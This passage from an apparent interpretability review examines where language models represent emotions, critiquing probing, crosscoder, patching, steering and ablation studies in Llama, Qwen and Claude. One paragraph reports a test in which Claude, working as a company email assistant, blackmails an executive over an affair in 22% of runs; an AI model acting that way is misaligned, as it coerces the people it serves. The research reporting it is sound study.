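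*Reading Between the Layers*, a post on LessWrong, reports results for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles performed better on unfamiliar tasks when they received activations from more layers. In one example, an oracle given three layers identified a prompt's language, while one given a single layer did not. Performance also increased with the number of resampled training examples, so the effect of adding layers needs to be separated from the effect of adding examples.

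The amount of data used to train the probe may explain some of the disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared reading the last token with a learned average over the last several tokens. The last token alone was best with 100 labels, but with 10,000 labels the average reduced the probe's error by 0.025 to 0.046. Joining several layers probably involves a similar trade-off. The study also found that the best single layer was 64 to 80% of the way through all seven Qwen2.5 models, so comparing several layers with the last layer alone would exaggerate the benefit of using several.

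Some methods limit the number of layers a probe uses. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) starts with the best layer and adds the next-ranked one only if performance improves. This keeps the probe small but adds choices that can overfit, so the final score should be measured on data not used to make them. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) instead combines tokens within each layer and then combines the layers, using up to 35 million trainable parameters. Such a probe may classify sentiment well, but it can compute much of the answer itself, so its success is weak evidence of what any layer had already computed.

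The choice of layer may also matter less than the prompt. In an analysis of 2,000 deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the design of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the layer did. Combining layers also cannot correct labels that don't separate the two speakers. If the user and the assistant share an emotion in 90% of the training dialogues, a probe on 32 layers can learn to predict one speaker's emotion from the other's, just as a probe on one layer can.

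### Sparse features shared between layers

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to several layers. It computes one set of features from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

f = ReLU(Σ E(l) h(l) + b), h′(l) = D(l) f + b(l)

E(l) and D(l) are the encoder and decoder for layer l. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) credits the method to Lindsey and colleagues (2024) and describes its training objective, which combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the length of the decoder vectors. *fmxcoders* (2026) presents a variant for finding features that span layers.

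Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so a "sad" feature can remain the same feature while its direction changes between layers. The vectors' lengths show how strongly the feature contributes to each layer. If they are near zero up to layer 7 and large from layer 8 onwards, layer 8 is a good candidate for where the information first appears at that token. This is still indirect evidence, because the encoder computes the feature's activation from all the layers together, so the activation can depend on layer 20.

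In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next, working backwards from the output. In eight language models, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than they did with comparable methods. This could help researchers follow a state through the network. But the training also favours information that persists across layers, so it might miss a signal that one layer writes and the next deletes.

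As with sparse autoencoders, a researcher still has to interpret the features. A feature that is active on an assistant's reply to a sad user could be responding to the user's sadness, the assistant's sympathy or the word "sorry". Testing it on dialogues that vary these three independently would show which one it responds to.

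## Do the layers found by probing influence what the model does?

A probe can be right about a user's sadness at layer 12 even if nothing the model computes afterwards depends on it. Suppose each activation has two entries, both 1 for sad texts and 0 for others, and later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first entry is always right, but changing that entry has no effect on the reply. More generally, the later components take in weighted sums of the activation, apart from some rescaling. If one of them uses the weights r, adding α times a direction d changes what it receives by

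r · (h + αd) − r · h = α (r · d)

If r · d is zero for every later component, the model doesn't use the direction, however well it separates the classes. In the example, the difference-in-means direction is (1, 1), which includes the second entry, so adding it would change the reply. Two probes at the same layer can therefore both be perfectly accurate even though the model uses only one of their directions.

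Sofroniew and colleagues found a vector in Claude that is active during a behavior but probably doesn't cause it. In one test, the model works as a company's email assistant, learns of an executive's affair, and resorts to blackmail in 22% of runs. The "anger deflection" vector became more active as the model wrote the blackmail email, but steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed. The vector probably reflects the email's calm, professional wording rather than hidden anger that drives the blackmail.

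### Patching, steering and ablation

To test whether the model uses information at a layer, researchers change the activations there and observe the output. Activation patching copies the activation at layer l and token t from a run on a source text into a run on a target text:

h_target(l, t) ← h_source(l, t)

Steering adds a direction d with a chosen strength α:

h(l, t) ← h(l, t) + α d

Ablation removes something. It can remove one direction, as in Henry's experiments, or replace a component's whole output with zeros or random numbers.

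| Intervention | What a change in the output shows | Why the output may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Something that differs between the two texts at this layer and token affects the answer, though it need not be the emotion | The information is at another token, or later attention retrieves it from the target text again |
| Steering | Later layers can respond to this direction, though they may not do so on ordinary texts | The added vector is too small, or the layer represents the state in another direction |
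| Ablation | The model needs what the researcher removed, or the removal disrupted other processing | Another copy of the information takes its place |

All three methods test a layer at particular tokens. Suppose a prompt ends in "Answer:". Patching only the colon at layer 0 can't do anything, because its embedding is the same in both texts. Patching every token at layer 0 always works, because it is the same as swapping the texts. Patching only the colon at the last layer also always works, because the model predicts the next word from that vector. The informative result is the layer at which patching the colon starts to work.

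### Emotion inference in Llama 3.2 1B

Tak and colleagues used all three methods on the task from their probing study, in which the model reads a short account of an event and names the writer's emotion. For patching, they paired accounts with different emotions and copied activations at the last token from one to the other. They counted a patch as successful only if the model then named the exact emotion of the account the activations came from.

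In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the residual stream had no effect in the early layers. From about layer 10 onwards, it usually transferred the emotion. Patching only the output of the attention steps is more informative, because that output doesn't accumulate from layer to layer. This worked only around layers 9 to 11, and patching the feed-forward steps worked only in slightly later layers. The researchers suggest that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from the text into the last token, and that the feed-forward steps then process it. The other nine models also had a limited range of effective layers, mostly in the middle.

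The layer numbers are approximate because the main experiments patched five neighbouring layers at once and labelled the result by the middle one. For the residual stream at the last token, patching layers 8 to 12 has the same effect as patching layer 12 alone, since each replacement overwrites the one before. A success at "layer 10" may therefore show only that layer 12 contains the emotion. For the attention steps, the researchers also patched three layers at a time and single layers. Success fell with fewer layers but still peaked at layer 10.

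Ablation gave a similar result. Replacing the output of the layer 10 attention step at the last token with zeros, or with random numbers of the same overall size, clearly reduced accuracy. Removing an attention step after layer 10 made little difference, even when it was removed at every token. This is good evidence that the model has gathered the information for its answer by about the layer where probe accuracy levels off.

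Tak and colleagues also checked whether these layers simply move any answer to the last token. Using the same prompt format, they asked the model for the first word of each text instead of the emotion. The final layers mattered most for this task. The control is useful but rather easy to pass, because copying a word requires no judgement about the event. In a harder control, the model would have to say where the event took place or who caused it.

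It is also unclear whether patching transfers a judgement about the writer or just the answer, because by layer 12 the last token may already contain something close to the word "anger". One could test this by patching from a prompt that asks for the emotion in English into one that asks for it in French. If the model then answered "colère", the patch would have transferred more than an English word.

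### Changing how the model appraises an event

Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions arise from how people evaluate their situation. The people who wrote the accounts also rated the events from 1 to 5 on such evaluations, including pleasantness and other-agency, the degree to which someone else was responsible. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled "pride" and rated 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency. "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labeled "fear" and rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

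Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict each rating. From a probe's direction v they removed everything that the directions for the other appraisals could account for, which left a vector z. They then steered with it:

h ← h + β z / ‖z‖

At layer 9, the answers changed much as the theory predicts. Raising pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride" answers, and lowering it produced more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Raising other-agency produced more "anger", and lowering it produced more "guilt". Raising pleasantness and lowering other-agency together made the model answer "pride" more often and stop answering "joy", which makes sense because people are usually proud of things they did themselves.

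The same interventions had much less effect in the late layers. The appraisal directions there were nearly at right angles to the emotion directions, so adding an appraisal direction no longer moved the activation towards an emotion. In the early layers, strong steering towards pleasantness made joy and pride less common. The researchers suggest that the middle layers overwrite early changes, but that would explain a missing effect better than a reversed one. More likely, the added vector was so large that it disrupted other processing.

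These results show that the model's answer depends on activations near layer 9 in a way that fits appraisal theory, but not that the model works out appraisals first and derives the emotion from them. Pleasant events in the data are mostly labelled with pleasant emotions, so a probe for pleasantness will partly learn a direction from sadness to joy. Adding that direction would change the answer even if the model never appraised anything. Tak and colleagues accept that appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions. Training the probes on accounts with the same emotion but different appraisal ratings, such as fear of a person and fear of a storm, would give appraisal directions that depend less on the emotion labels.

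### "Blissful" and "hostile" preferences in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs from a list of 64. From the answers, they gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

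They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing the activity. In the middle layers, activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

The steering experiment added a vector half as long as a typical activation at that layer to the descriptions of half of the activities, left the other half unchanged, and repeated all the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had preferred to some alternative half the time would now win about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

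Across 35 vectors, the more strongly a vector's activation had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed the scores (r = 0.85). Probing predicted quite well which directions would affect the choice. However, the 35 vectors are not independent tests. A vector's correlation with preference mostly follows how pleasant its emotion is (r = 0.76), so a single valence direction might produce much of the pattern.

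Probing did not predict where steering would have a strong effect. In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated both measurements across layers for "blissful" and "hostile". The correlation with preference was largely the same throughout, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads there use the emotion vectors on the activity's words to choose between the options. If so, a vector added in a late layer would come too late to affect those heads.

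Some of the change in preference may have occurred because steering made the model less able to identify the activity. When the researchers asked the model to describe an activity while steering at strength 0.3, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it could still identify the activity. At 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment, the description no longer mentioned fraud. The researchers also charted the change in preference at other strengths, and the results at weaker strengths are easier to interpret.

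### Do good and bad news take effect at different depths?

Venkatesh concluded from patching that bad news affects the reply from earlier layers than good news does. Venkatesh measured the effect on the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted". Each message's "top layer" is the one where patching has the maximum effect on this difference.

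The result depends on whether "maximum" means the largest signed value or the largest absolute value, which the paper leaves unclear. Bad news should lower the score. Suppose the effects at five successive depths are 0, −1, −3, −4 and −4 for bad news, and 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 for good news. The largest signed value for bad news is 0, at the first depth, where patching has no effect, while for good news it is 4, near the end. Bad news would then seem to take effect early, even though both kinds of news act at the same layers.

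The paper's heatmaps suggest this may have happened. Bright cells mark positive effects, and dark cells mark small or negative ones. Venkatesh describes stronger activity in the early layers for bad news, but those cells should be dark if bad news had its effect there. Choosing the top layer by the absolute value of the effect would show whether this happened.

The steering results also fit this explanation. Venkatesh computed a direction for each kind of news at its typical top layer and added it to neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book. At strength 10, adding the good-news direction made the score more positive for 92 to 100% of the sentences in the three models, and subtracting it made the score more negative for 70 to 84%, so steering at the later layers can shift the reply either way. The bad-news direction from the early layers had roughly the opposite of the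 intended effect in Llama-3.2-1B and little effect in the two Qwen models. Steering at the early layers should have worked better if bad news mattered most there. However, this comparison of layers isn't fair, because a vector of length 10 is large relative to an early activation and much smaller relative to a late one.

In the first of Venkatesh's two further checks, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it for the same topic in 69 to 85% of cases. This rules out a response to the topic alone, but the rates are almost exactly what multiplying the separate accuracies for good and bad news would give (for Llama, 0.79 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70). In the second, the difference in depth also appeared within most kinds of news, although for career news in Qwen2.5-3B it was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.069). Neither check can detect an error in how the top layer was chosen. There is not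 yet good evidence that good and bad news take effect at different depths.

### Does locating a state show where to change it?

An objection from research on how models store facts applies to all these experiments. Researchers often support a claim to have located a fact in a model by editing the model there and showing that its answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this evidence is incomplete. A successful edit does not by itself show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the model has to be edited there, or that it is the best place to edit. In the paper's experiments, where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where editing worked best.

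Localization identifies where a model normally gets its answer, but an edit at a different layer can also change that answer. For example, if a model retrieves the capital of France at layer 6, an edit at layer 12 can still make it answer "Rome" by overriding what arrives from layer 6.

The emotion studies answer part of the objection. Ablations by Tak and colleagues suggest that the attention step at layer 10 is necessary for the model to name the emotion. The appraisal experiments worked best at layer 9, close to where patching had located the processing.

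But the best place to intervene depends on the intervention. The same researchers also tried adding an emotion probe's direction to the activations. This failed in the early layers but worked well from layer 9 onwards, including in layers where patching the attention output did nothing. So a researcher can make the model answer "fear" by intervening at layers other than those where it normally infers fear. The results from Claude support the objection more directly, because the correlation with preference was about equally strong at layers where steering worked and at layers where it didn't.

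None of this is an exact test, because the original objection concerns permanent edits to the model's weights, while the emotion studies changed activations during a single run. To repeat the comparison for emotions, one could retrain one layer at a time so that the model classifies a certain kind of message as fear, and check whether the retraining works best at the layers that patching identifies.

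### Reading the user or changing the tone of the reply

If steering makes a reply more soothing, it may have changed the model's estimate of how the user feels, or only the style of the reply. Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by choosing which tokens to steer. In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only tokens in the user's message. The effect had to reach the answer through attention, so steering must have changed how the model processed the request, although it changed the model's evaluation of an activity, not of the user.

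Steering during the reply is harder to interpret. In another experiment, researchers asked Claude "How does he feel?" and applied emotion vectors to the opening words of its answer, "He feels". Each vector made its own emotion word more likely. With the "happy" vector, Claude invented a man with a wide smile. When the answer began "I feel", the same vectors changed how Claude described itself, though less strongly, and it often expressed doubt that it felt anything. The sentence, rather than the vector, seems to determine whose emotion is described. The vectors also favour their own emotion words through the model's output step, so a higher probability of "sad" after "He feels" need not reflect any judgement about the man.

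Much of the work on controlling emotion concerns only the tone of what the model writes. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* identifies the neurons and attention heads behind six basic emotions and combines them into circuits. Adjusting these circuits made the model express a chosen emotion more accurately than prompting or ordinary steering did. This is good evidence that the components can produce emotional text, but a model could use different components to recognise a user's sadness. The study covers only English, and it is unknown whether the circuits survive further training. Choi and Weber also report that directions from their probes change the valence of generated text, which concerns tone as well.

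Bollepally and colleagues measured attention to emotion-related words in the user's message while the model wrote its reply, but did not intervene on the model. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer 200 messages in one or two sentences, in the role of a medical assistant. Each emotion-related word received 1.89 times as much attention as the message's other words. The difference was largest at layers 10 to 15, which include layer 11, where their probe had done best.

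The overlap is suggestive, but the researchers selected the emotion-related words by their similarity to the user's emotion at layer 11. This selection probably favors verbs and nouns over words like "the", which may get little attention in any task. Comparing the selected words with equally informative but unemotional ones would show whether emotion itself attracts attention. They also point out that attention does not show what caused the reply.

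They then measured how closely the message and the reply each matched the direction for the user's emotion at layer 11. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for messages to 0.125 for replies. It fell most for furious users, by 0.269, and rose slightly for grateful ones. They ran each reply through the model without the user's message, so the lower score for furious users shows only that the replies were worded less angrily than the messages. The model may have represented the user's fury and answered calmly because of it.

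The best evidence on how the model reads the user is still that Claude offered reassurance when steered with the other-speaker vector for fear. This shows that the model can respond to such a direction as it would to a frightened user. To test whether it normally relies on that direction, a researcher could remove it from one layer at a time while the model answers someone who describes being afraid. If removing it from the middle layers stops the reassurance but leaves the reply fluent and on topic, those layers help the model respond to the user's fear.
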